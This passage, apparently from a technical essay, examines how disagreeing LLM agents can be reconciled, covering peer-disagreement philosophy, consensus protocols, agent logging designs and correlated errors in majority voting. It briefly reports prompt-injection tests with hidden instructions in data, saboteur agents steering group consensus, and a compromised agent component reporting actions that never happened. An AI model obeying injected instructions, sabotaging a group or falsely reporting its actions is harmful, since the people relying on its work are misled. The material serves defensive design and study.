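The theorem is that every model in which agents end up agreeing has some slight variation in which they don't. This doesn't mean that agreement usually fails. In a standard version of the model, agreement survives if the agents' uncertainty has thin tails, like a normal distribution, and fails if it has thick ones. The agents' probabilities may also stay close for a long time before they diverge. Still, a longer log won't necessarily bring A and B to agreement. A thousand more traces like entry 23 would not help, because A and B disagree about what such a trace indicates.

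### Does the evidence support only one answer?

If neither A nor B has made a mistake, they differ in their priors or their likelihood ratios. Philosophers disagree about whether both could then be rational. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a claim rational. Permissivists deny this.

The permissivist position fits with Bayes' rule, which specifies how to update a prior but not which one to start from. In *Plausible Permissivism*, a draft defending the view, Titelbaum and Kopec describe a prior as a person's standards for judging evidence, which determine in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn. Permissivists accept more than one set of standards, but not necessarily all of them. In an example of Patrick Suppes's, a man has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never had rotten ones, yet he gives a probability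 of 2/3 to the next ones being rotten. A permissivist can call him unreasonable without naming a single correct probability.

Roger White has argued for uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude toward a claim. If the same evidence allowed a rational person to believe either a claim or its opposite, he argues, something other than the evidence would decide which one they believed. He asks what the point of weighing the evidence would be in that case, since they might as well take a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random.

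Titelbaum and Kopec reply by imagining a room of ten people who have the same evidence but reason about it differently. For any yes-or-no question, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one. Which person is wrong changes unpredictably, so each has a 90% chance of being right by reasoning from the evidence, compared with 50% by taking the pill. Reasoning can therefore be well worth doing even though two people who reason properly sometimes reach opposite answers.

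A defender of uniqueness could answer that the ten don't have the same evidence, because each also knows how their own reasoning came out. Titelbaum and Kopec object that if a person's own verdict counted as evidence, wrongly judging that the log supports a claim could make it rational to believe the claim. A simpler answer, which the example doesn't rule out, is that the odd one out made a mistake. The example shows that permissivism is coherent and that White's pill isn't a good comparison, but not that permissivism is true.

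Intuitions about whether the same evidence can justify different beliefs seem to depend on how finely one measures belief. It is plausible that the evidence can't justify both accepting and rejecting a claim. But as Kelly (2010) observes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, it is much less plausible that confidence of 0.79 is irrational if 0.80 is rational. Permissivists think the same evidence can justify different attitudes. According to *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* (2023), they have mostly looked for single counterexamples and have yet to explain when evidence permits several attitudes and when it permits one.

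The outage log has a claim of each kind. Nobody can reasonably reject p after converting the timestamp, and permissivists agree, since they think all acceptable standards coincide where the evidence settles the matter. For q, the dispute between uniqueness and permissivism makes a practical difference. Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, notes that if uniqueness is true, at least one party to any dispute over shared evidence has responded to it less than rationally. An engineer who accepts uniqueness should therefore keep looking for the fault in A's or B's reasoning. A permissivist engineer can stop once the reasoning of both has passed a check, and record that the answer depends on the prior.

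### Splitting the difference or standing firm

Suppose A now hears B's verdict. Philosophers use the idea of an epistemic peer to discuss whether A should change its mind. According to McGlynn's (2007) report of a talk by the philosopher Adam Elga, you count someone as your peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

*What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) quotes the standard example, from David Christensen. Five friends are sharing a restaurant bill equally. One works out in their head that each share is $43, and another, just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Most people think that both should become less confident in their answers. Kelly offers a similar case with two equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72. It would be silly for either owner to trust their own thermometer more because it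 is theirs.

According to the equal-weight view, you should always give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends this view by working out what would follow from favoring yourself. Suppose A and B have disagreed on 100 claims and nobody has checked any of the answers. A started out regarding B as its equal, but in each dispute it thinks itself 70% likely to be right. A must then expect that it was right in about 70 of the 100, a record that only a better reader would have. So A could conclude that it is the better reader just by disagreeing with B often enough, which is absurd.

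Elga also gives the main objections to the equal-weight view. Able people disagree about nearly every hard question in politics, philosophy and science, so the view seems to rule out firm opinions on any of them. Elga replies that people who disagree about one political question usually disagree about a dozen related ones too, and so seldom regard each other as peers. Another objection is that if you have 99 peers, your own careful study of the evidence should apparently count for only a hundredth of your final opinion. This is less worrying than it sounds if the 99 really did reason separately. Weatherson remarks that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, so by its own standard its supporters ought to have doubts about it.

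The right-reasons view is the main rival. In the version Kelly defended in 2005, how far each party should move depends on whose original opinion better reflects the evidence. The dispute between A and C over p shows the view's appeal. A converted the timestamp correctly and C didn't. If they split the difference, they give A's correct reading no more weight than C's mistake and end up undecided about something the log has settled. It seems wrong that C's carelessness should make it reasonable for A to doubt a sound inference.

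An obvious objection is that C would say the same about A. Its own reasoning looks correct to each of them, so neither can follow the advice "stand firm if you reasoned correctly" without already knowing who is right. Supporters of the right-reasons view can accept this, because they are describing what makes a belief reasonable, and a person may be unreasonable without being able to tell. By 2010 Kelly himself had moved somewhat, to what he calls the Total Evidence View, on which the original evidence and a peer's disagreement both count. Worsnip's *What Disagreement about Disagreement?* also takes a middle position, in which some disagreements call for a radical change of mind and others for almost none.

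Much of this dispute is about how much weight people in a disagreement should give their own opinions. That question doesn't arise for a system that combines the verdicts of A, B and C, because it has no opinion of its own. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions should clearly get equal weight until something distinguishes them, as with the thermometers. But unlike the friends in the restaurant, who only compare answers, the system can check each agent's reasoning against the log. The right-reasons view is partly right here, because a reading that passes the check deserves more weight than one that fails.

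### What another agent's verdict is evidence of

Nothing about the outage reaches B except through the log. If A had already drawn everything from the log that it supports, then, writing E for the log and V for B's verdict,

$$P(q \mid E, V) = P(q \mid E)$$

and B's verdict would tell A nothing more about the outage. Konigsberg draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that LLMs have no beliefs, and that when two of them diverge this is information about the models and none about the world. A thermometer, he says, tracks temperature without believing that it is cold.

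But people rightly change their minds about the temperature when they read a thermometer. Whether B has beliefs matters less than whether its verdicts are right more often than chance would make them. If they are, they help any reader who might have misread the log. What A really has to go on is that its own reading came out in favor of q, and B's verdict is evidence about whether that reading went wrong. (B's model may also have learned more about outages in training, and so have a better prior. That is another reason for A to listen.)

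Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on about 81 and both wrong on about 1. They will disagree on about 18, and each will be right on half of those. So an agent that was 90% sure of its answer should drop to 50% on learning that the other disagrees. If they agree, the chance that they are right rises to 81 out of 82, or nearly 99%.

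That 50% assumes that yes and no were equally likely to begin with. In general, if π is the prior probability of the claim, one agent accepts it and the other rejects it, the odds become

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When two equally reliable agents disagree, their verdicts cancel and leave the prior probability. If releases cause 30% of a company's outages, and the agents disagree about whether a release caused this outage, the probability that it did goes back to 30%. The agent that cleared the release is then more likely to be right than the one that blamed it. So although the agents are equally reliable in general, they aren't peers about this claim by Elga's definition, which requires them to be equally likely to be right when they disagree about it.

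A disagreement can matter even when one agent is more reliable than the other. If yes and no start out equally likely, and an agent that is right 90% of the time hears a contrary verdict from one that is right 70% of the time, its odds of being right fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79%. When two agents are equally reliable and neither answer was likelier at the start, each is right in half of their disagreements, whether or not their errors are independent. In Titelbaum and Kopec's room, the errors aren't independent because exactly one person is wrong each time, yet a person who meets someone who disagrees should still drop from 90% to 50%. How much agreement should raise confidence does depend on how the errors are related, and two people from that room who agree are certain to be right.

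An average accuracy of 90% can hide large differences between claims. Suppose that half the claims are easy, with each agent right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 81% of the time. The agents will disagree on about 2% of the easy claims and 31% of the hard ones, so about 94% of their disagreements will be about hard claims. Konigsberg accepts divergence as a sign that a question is difficult or ambiguous. The sign isn't perfect, because the agents disagree about p as well as q, and p was easy for any agent that noticed the offset.

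## What distributed consensus settles and what it leaves open

Long before LLM agents existed, engineers worked out how several machines can keep the same record even when some of them fail. The evidence log in the outage example may well sit on such a group of machines, and so may the shared state. The methods that keep these machines in agreement settle which claims the system recorded and in what order. The way they work shows why they can't also settle the dispute between A, B and C over which claims are right.

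### One order and fixed rules

The basic method is state machine replication. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* defines a state machine as a set of variables and the commands that change them. The sequence of commands must completely determine the output, regardless of time or other activity in the system. A program that keeps reading a temperature sensor at its own pace is not a state machine, because its output depends on how fast it runs.

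Suppose three servers each hold a copy of the shared state and receive the commands "set r to accepted" and "set r to rejected". A server that processes them in that order ends with r rejected, while one that processes them in the opposite order ends with r accepted, even though both executed the commands correctly. Schneider therefore requires every working copy to receive every command and all copies to process the commands in the same order. If the copies also start from the same state, they end in the same state without having to compare their states.

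Getting one order out of machines that crash and messages that arrive late is the job of a consensus protocol. The classic one is Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which is notoriously hard to follow. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, designed Raft to give an equivalent result in a way that people can understand. It works roughly like this:

1. The servers elect a leader, and every command goes to the leader.
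2. The leader adds the command to the end of its own log and sends it to the other servers.
3. Once a majority of the servers have stored the command, the leader commits it, which makes the entry permanent. The leader carries out the command and replies, and the other servers then carry it out too.
4. If the other servers stop hearing from the leader, one of them asks for votes to replace it. A server refuses to vote for any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.

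The protocol is safe because any two majorities overlap. In a group of five, a majority is three, and two sets of three must have a server in common. So at least one of the servers that elect a new leader already holds the latest committed entry, and it would not have voted for a candidate that lacked it. A group of five can lose two servers and keep working, but it stops if it loses three, because continuing could produce two different records.

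### Agreement, validity and termination

A consensus protocol is meant to guarantee three properties. Agreement means no two working machines decide on different values. Validity means some machine proposed the value they decide on. Termination means every working machine eventually decides.

Validity is much weaker than it sounds. If A, B and C put p through such a protocol, "rejected" is a valid outcome because C proposed it. If all three had overlooked the time offset in entry 17 and proposed "rejected", it would have been the only valid outcome.

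No consensus protocol can guarantee a decision under all conditions. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages can take arbitrarily long and the machines have no clocks to time each other with, a single crash at a bad moment can keep any protocol from ever deciding, even if the network delivers every message correctly. This is because the other machines can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one.

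Say the machines must choose 0 or 1, and each starts with its own proposal. The first of the proof's two steps shows that some starting position leaves both results possible. If every starting position fixed the result, changing one machine's proposal at a time could turn a start that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, and one of those changes would flip the result. But if the machine whose proposal changed died before sending anything, the others couldn't tell the two starts apart, so they would have to decide the same way in both.

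The other step shows that an undecided group can stay undecided. Whichever message is due next, delivering certain other messages before it can keep both results possible after it arrives. Repeating this forever delivers every message, and the group never decides.

Fischer and his coauthors say that consensus is still possible in practice, but that protocols need realistic assumptions about timing. Raft, for instance, uses time limits. Bad clocks and long delays can stop a Raft group from making progress, but by design they can't make its logs disagree.

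### Machines that misbehave

Raft assumes that a server fails by stopping. A server with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different peers. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol that tolerates such faults and ran a file system on it that was 3% slower than an ordinary unreplicated one.

Tolerating f Byzantine machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines in all. Let n be the total. The group can't wait to hear from everybody, because the f faulty machines may never answer, so it must be able to proceed after n − f replies. But the silent machines may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies came from faulty ones. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, and they must outnumber the faulty ones:

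$$n - 2f > f, \quad \text{so} \quad n > 3f$$

One faulty machine therefore takes a group of four, and a group of three like A, B and C can't tolerate any.

A bigger group would not deal with C's mistake about entry 17, because the protocol does not count it as a fault. C read the log, reported its conclusion and sent everyone the same message, so the protocol would record its mistake faithfully. Schneider calls a component faulty when its behavior departs from its specification. An engineer could write a specification for p ("convert every timestamp to UTC, then compare"), and C would then be faulty. Nobody can write a specification for q that tells an agent which function the trace in entry 23 came from, so neither A nor B is faulty on q, and adding machines would not change that.

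Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, and they suggest making this true by running a different implementation of the code and a different operating system on each machine. Three agents built on the same model have almost none of this diversity.

### Writing the reading into the log

State machine replication depends on fixed rules, which an LLM doesn't follow when it reads a log. A, B and C received the same 40 entries in the same order, as Schneider requires, and still ended with different claims. Even a single agent that replays the log after a crash can reach a different conclusion than before. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that an agent acts on outside systems that it has no private copy of. A server can safely replay "set r to rejected", but an agent that replays "withdraw the release" might withdraw a newer one.

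Ordinary software has a small version of the same problem. Castro and Liskov's file system stores the time each file last changed, and its copies would diverge if each read its own clock. Instead, one machine reads its clock and attaches the time to the command, and the group agrees on the two together. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty machine could send the same wrong time to all the others, so the others need a fixed rule for judging whether the time is acceptable. Alternatively, several machines can propose a time and every machine can use the median.

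The remedy for LLM agents is the same. Each agent reads the log once, and the system appends the agent's conclusion as a new entry. In the outage example, the reports of A, B and C become entries 41, 42 and 43. Anyone who later rebuilds the shared state reads "C rejects p" from entry 43 and doesn't run C again. Every copy of the log then gives the same result, even if the models would answer differently on a second run. Several recent designs work this way, and they differ mostly in what they do after recording the conclusions.

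LogAct, the design by Balakrishnan and colleagues, splits an agent into parts that communicate only through the log. One part calls the model and appends the model's output and the intended action. Voters read the intended action and append votes. A decider reads the votes and appends "commit" or "abort", and another part carries out the action only after a commit. Because the log holds the model's output, the part that calls the model can restart after a crash and recover its exact conversation.

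The order of entries settles some conflicts outright. Suppose a replacement for the model-calling part starts up while the old one is still running. The replacement appends an entry that puts it in charge. If that entry is at position 9 and the old part's next intention is at position 10, every reader ignores the intention.

Voters, which may be fixed rules or LLMs, judge whether an intention is a good idea, and a policy determines how their votes are counted. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested an older model on tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. The log worked equally well under each policy, but the results differed. With no voters, 48.2% of the attacks succeeded. With a voter that applied fixed rules, 1.4% did, but the agent's success on its ordinary tasks fell from 81.4% to 49.5% because the rules also blocked useful actions. When an LLM voter could overrule the rules,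 ordinary success recovered to 78.4% and attacks stayed at 1.4%. An LLM had written the rules after studying the same model's runs, so the 1.4% figure is optimistic.

ActiveGraph, the system Nakajima describes, stores each model response under a hash, a short code computed from the whole request. When someone replays the log, the system looks up the hash and returns the stored response without calling the model. In Nakajima's example, an agent system researches three companies for an investor, producing 671 log entries and 103 model calls. Two replays of this run give identical logs. Nakajima claims determinism only for replaying an existing log, not for running an agent.

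Stored responses also make it cheap to test why an agent reached its conclusion. A user can branch a run at any entry, change one thing and continue from there, paying only for the model calls that follow. For example, an engineer could branch C's run just before it read entry 17, add a line about time offsets to its instructions, and see whether it still rejected p.

The investment example also included one contradiction between claims, which the system stored as a separate object but did not resolve. Nakajima also leaves open how to order entries when several agents write to one graph at the same time, as A, B and C do.

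*AgileLog* keeps agents' conclusions off the main log until they pass a check. Each agent can write to a fork, a low-overhead copy that keeps receiving new entries from the main log while its own additions stay private. If the additions pass, the system promotes the fork, which adds them to the main log. If not, it deletes the fork. The check happens outside the log. A person or a reviewing agent can do it, or a copy of a program that reads the log can run on the fork to see if anything breaks.

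When several agents write on rival forks of this kind, only the first promotion succeeds, and the system deletes the other forks. If A and B each recorded a verdict on q and A's fork was promoted first, B's verdict would be deleted. Unless someone has compared the forks, this is as arbitrary as letting the last writer win. While such a fork is waiting for a decision, nobody can read the main log past the point where the fork began. A dispute like the one over q, which no check can settle, could hold up every reader, so *AgileLog* advises agents to do their analysis elsewhere and create the fork only once they know what they want to write.

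### What the record proves

This kind of log is good evidence of who concluded what. In LogAct, only voters have permission to append votes, so an agent can't forge one. In ActiveGraph, each claim links back to the model call that produced it and to the document it came from. *L3M* even logs the decision to ignore an incoming message, and a replay reads that decision instead of making it again.

Consensus does not establish which agent was right. As long as the log exists, entry 43 will show that C rejected p. Every replay will reproduce C's mistake, and Raft will copy it to all five servers. This repeatability could mislead a careless reader, because in most of science a result that comes out the same every time has earned some trust. A replay gives the same result because it repeats C's recorded decision without redoing the work behind it.

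The guarantee also does not ensure that the log matches what happened. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider an agent that runs harmful code, which alters the part of the agent that carries out its actions. That part could then report results that never happened, and the log would still be complete and in order.

The record does help with the truth, because it links a claim to its evidence. If entry 43 records that C rejected p because of entries 14 and 17, a checker can go straight to those two timestamps. The protocol doesn't do this checking, but without the link a checker would have to start again with all 40 entries.

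### Letting the agents agree among themselves

A protocol can record the claims of A, B and C but can't merge them, so a designer might have the agents exchange messages to agree on one answer. *Can AI Agents Agree?* uses a number-choosing game to show how unreliable that can be.

Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it saw what the others had proposed, made a new proposal with a short justification, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or failed after 50 rounds. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number (agreement) and one of them had started with it (validity). The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16.

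Groups with no saboteurs succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. The larger model succeeded in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that some agents might be malicious and in 75.4% without the warning, although no agents were malicious in either case. Adding one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents lowered the success rate, mainly because more runs ran out of time. The groups seldom agreed on a bad number.

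On the runs without saboteurs, a very short program would have scored 100% by having every agent send its number to all the others and adopt the smallest. The agents failed because they had no fixed rule and had to improvise one together. These are small models, and a current frontier model would probably think of this rule or something like it, but it still makes more sense to use a few lines of code than to leave the task to conversation.

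Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, put some of that code around the agents. They used an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with 15 honest agents and a growing number of saboteurs trying to pull the group toward the extremes. A suitable protocol could withstand up to seven saboteurs under the 3f + 1 rule, since 15 + 7 = 22 = 3 × 7 + 1. Without the added code, the agents often failed with far fewer.

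The researchers then borrowed a filter from classical consensus research. If there may be f saboteurs, the program sorts the numbers that each agent is about to see and removes the f smallest and the f largest. The agent still chooses its own next proposal, but from what is left. These are the success rates at one temperature setting, with ten runs per cell:

| Saboteurs | Agents alone | Agents with the filter |
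|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

The agents did better against four saboteurs than against two, presumably by chance, since there were only ten runs. But the filter won or tied at every temperature tested, and its success rate never fell below 90%. Even without saboteurs, having the program remove six numbers from each end raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, so part of the benefit came from giving the agents a narrower range to choose from.

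The saboteurs here were easy to filter out because they pushed toward 0 and 50, and the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas say that a subtler saboteur could evade it by staying within the honest range. The filter also kept working with more than seven saboteurs, which is consistent with the theory because the theory implies only that some attack can succeed there.

The filter has a more basic problem when agents disagree about evidence, because it treats unusual answers as suspect even when they are correct. Suppose five agents each estimate how long after the first error the release went live. Two of them convert the offset in entry 17 correctly and answer −3 minutes, while the other three make C's mistake and answer 117. Removing one number from each end leaves −3, 117 and 117, so the group will drift toward agreement on 117, which is wrong.

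### When the agents don't share the evidence

So far every agent has had the whole log. In many real systems, workers each read part of the log and report to a lead agent, which writes the conclusion. Unlike A, B and C, the lead has only the reports, and this causes a different kind of failure.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, for example by changing a company's revenue in some files but not others. A good report would flag the mismatch. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) each did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with about the same budget each time. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could choose to use workers. In the third, workers had to do all the reading, each with its own share of the documents.

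| | Both figures read by someone | Conflict flagged in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Workers optional | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Workers required | 68.7% | 13.2% |

When workers had to do the reading, the system as a whole saw more of the evidence than a single agent did but flagged fewer of the conflicts. Most of the loss came when the workers reported back. In 301 conflicts, the workers had between them read both figures, but their reports included both in only 106. A revenue figure in one file looks ordinary to a worker who has read only that file, so the worker has no reason to mention it.

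Leads often missed a conflict even when both figures reached them. The lead's final report flagged the conflict 72.2% of the time when one worker had reported both figures, but only 17.1% of the time when the figures came from separate workers. A worker who reports both figures has probably noticed that they clash and may say so, but when they arrive in separate reports, the lead has to make the comparison.

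Those percentages come from about 72 and 35 cases. The workers' own choices determined which group each case fell into, so the second group might just have contained harder conflicts. As a rough check, the single agent flagged 33.3% and 28.6% of the same two sets, which suggests that the second was only slightly harder. The evidence covers only planted numbers in one kind of document, and the researchers found a few cases where the AI grader had given credit by mistake.

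When every agent reads the full log, no agent depends on another's summary of the evidence, so the loss at the handoff disappears. But whatever program or agent merges the reports of A, B and C still receives related claims from separate sources, as the lead does, and it needs an explicit step to compare their claims about p.

Dividing up the log would make the trouble over p much harder to find. Suppose one worker reads entries 1 to 15 and reports that the first error came at 14:05 UTC. Another reads the rest and reports that the release went live at 16:02, leaving out the UTC offset. The lead concludes that the release came almost two hours after the error. The lead has made the same mistake as C without misreading anything, and since the two reports don't conflict, nothing prompts it to check. If the second worker's report cites entry 17, the lead can at least open the entry and find the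 offset.

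## Majority voting when agents make the same mistakes

The easiest way to merge the reports of A, B and C is a majority vote. Two of the three accept p, so the shared state correctly records p as accepted. Voting needs no further model calls and doesn't require judging which agent reads logs best. But it improves on a single agent only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and agents built on LLMs often make the same ones.

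### The jury theorem

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right more often than not, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whichever answer is right, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a bigger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is always more likely to have a correct majority, and a very big one is almost certain to.

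If each of k voters is right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{m > k/2} \binom{k}{m} a^m (1-a)^{k-m}$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome with more than half the voters right. Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Nine such voters reach 90%, and 25 reach 98%.

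Majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is usually wrong, as it would with repeated runs of C if C usually misread the offset. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-oss-120B was right on 11.7% of single tries, but the majority answer from 25 tries was right 8.7% of the time. This is an extreme case, because the exam's makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed.

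### Misleading logs

Reading the same log makes agents' errors less independent, even if the agents run separately and never see each other's reports. Suppose a company has 100 outages, each with its own log. In 80 of them, the log points toward the true cause, and each agent has an 80% chance of getting it right. In the other 20, some entry points toward a wrong cause, and that chance is only 30%. Each agent is right on an average of 64 + 6 = 70 outages, the same 70% as before.

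A majority vote of nine agents gets about 98% of the straightforward outages right and about 10% of the misleading ones, or about 80% overall. The jury theorem, which assumes independent errors, would predict 90%. A thousand agents would also get about 80%, because most agents that read a misleading log make the same mistake.

These agents have correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same questions more often than chance would produce. Two of them are both wrong on 13% of the outages, compared with 9% for independent agents with the same accuracy. Dividing the difference by 0.3 × 0.7, the variance of a single agent's errors, gives a correlation of 0.19. Agents can also have correlated errors for other reasons, such as running on the same model or copying one another in a discussion. Agents that report probabilities have the same problem.

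### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the actual, correlated ones. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let its variance be σ². As with repeated runs of one agent, the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. For k votes with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance is larger, at σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys:

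$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The k votes count in full when ρ is 0 and as a single vote when ρ is 1. Adding voters without reducing ρ can't raise the effective number of votes above 1/ρ. The nine agents in the outage example count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.19), or about 3.6 independent votes. That fits their score of 80%, which is between the 78% for three independent voters and the 84% for five.

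### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

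On MNLI, the first collection of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never have raised the number above 2.6.

Kohli also simulated nine judges who made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones but voted independently. The table compares the real panel with this simulation and with the best single judge. It includes SNLI, a second collection of sentence pairs; AlphaNLI, where judges choose the more likely of two explanations; and RewardBench, where they choose the better of two AI answers.

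| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the simulation on the first three tasks and about 7 points short on the last. It never clearly beat its best member, but identifying the best judge requires some questions with known answers. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so a vote was about 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random.

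All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and that answer was correct on 90.9% of them. About one in 11 of these unanimous verdicts was therefore wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. If 55 people chose one label and 45 chose another, models that all side with the 45 count as making the same mistake. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Shared errors weaken the vote whatever their cause, but Kohli's simulation may attribute some to the judges that came from hard questions, because it accounted for difficulty in only three broad bands.

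Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, and a panel of the best judge from each company was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Do newer models differ?

Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025. Earlier evidence suggested that the problem would get worse as models improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors,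 but so did more accurate models, even across companies. This may be because strong models miss only the questions that have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

Models from 2026 look much the same as Kohli's. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average error correlations of 0.46 on an easier mix of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. The weakest models scored below 60%, which probably also hurt the vote. Neither study included the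 GPT-6 models.

Models can give similar answers without sharing any false beliefs. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models a string of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation as high as 0.35. On real questions whose answers were hard to check, the researchers pooled 125 votes from their five models, and no voting rule consistently beat asking once. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help either, because the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

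### What an average correlation can hide

The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how often a vote will be right. Suppose three agents answer 100 questions. Each is wrong on 20 of them, and any two are both wrong on 10, so the correlation is 0.375 and the effective number of votes is 1.7. Both rows of this table fit that description:

| Where the errors fall | Majority correct | At least one agent correct |
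|---|---|---|
| All three wrong on the same 10 questions, and each wrong alone on 10 others | 90 | 90 |
| Each pair wrong on its own 10 questions, and never all three | 70 | 100 |

In the first row, voting corrects every error that an agent makes alone, and the majority does better than any one agent. In the second row, every error comes from two agents at once, so they outvote the correct agent.

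Chen's main result is about questions that every agent gets wrong. If a system's answer always comes from one of its agents, the system gets these questions wrong too, whether it takes a vote or uses a program to pick an agent for each question. How often this happens can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of agents. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, all 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The estimate based on pair correlations was 2.1%. With only 17 such problems the true rate is uncertain, but the same gap appeared on harder mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

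The format of a question can affect how often every model gets it wrong. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, every model failed on 10 of them. In a large group, somebody will usually guess right among four options. Agents that only have to accept or reject "the release caused the outage" may therefore look more diverse than agents asked what caused it.

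Chen also formed every group of three from the 15 models and had each group vote. On average the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on the harder questions and 2 points below on the easier ones. Two weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are independent.

For the same reason, it can be a mistake to choose a second agent mainly for being different. If two agents wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept it with probability

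$$e_1 e_2 + \rho \sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) set out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. With two error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, both agents accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings that down to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% brings it down to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a change of about this size in 15 open models. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, it rose slightly.

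### Panels that beat their best member

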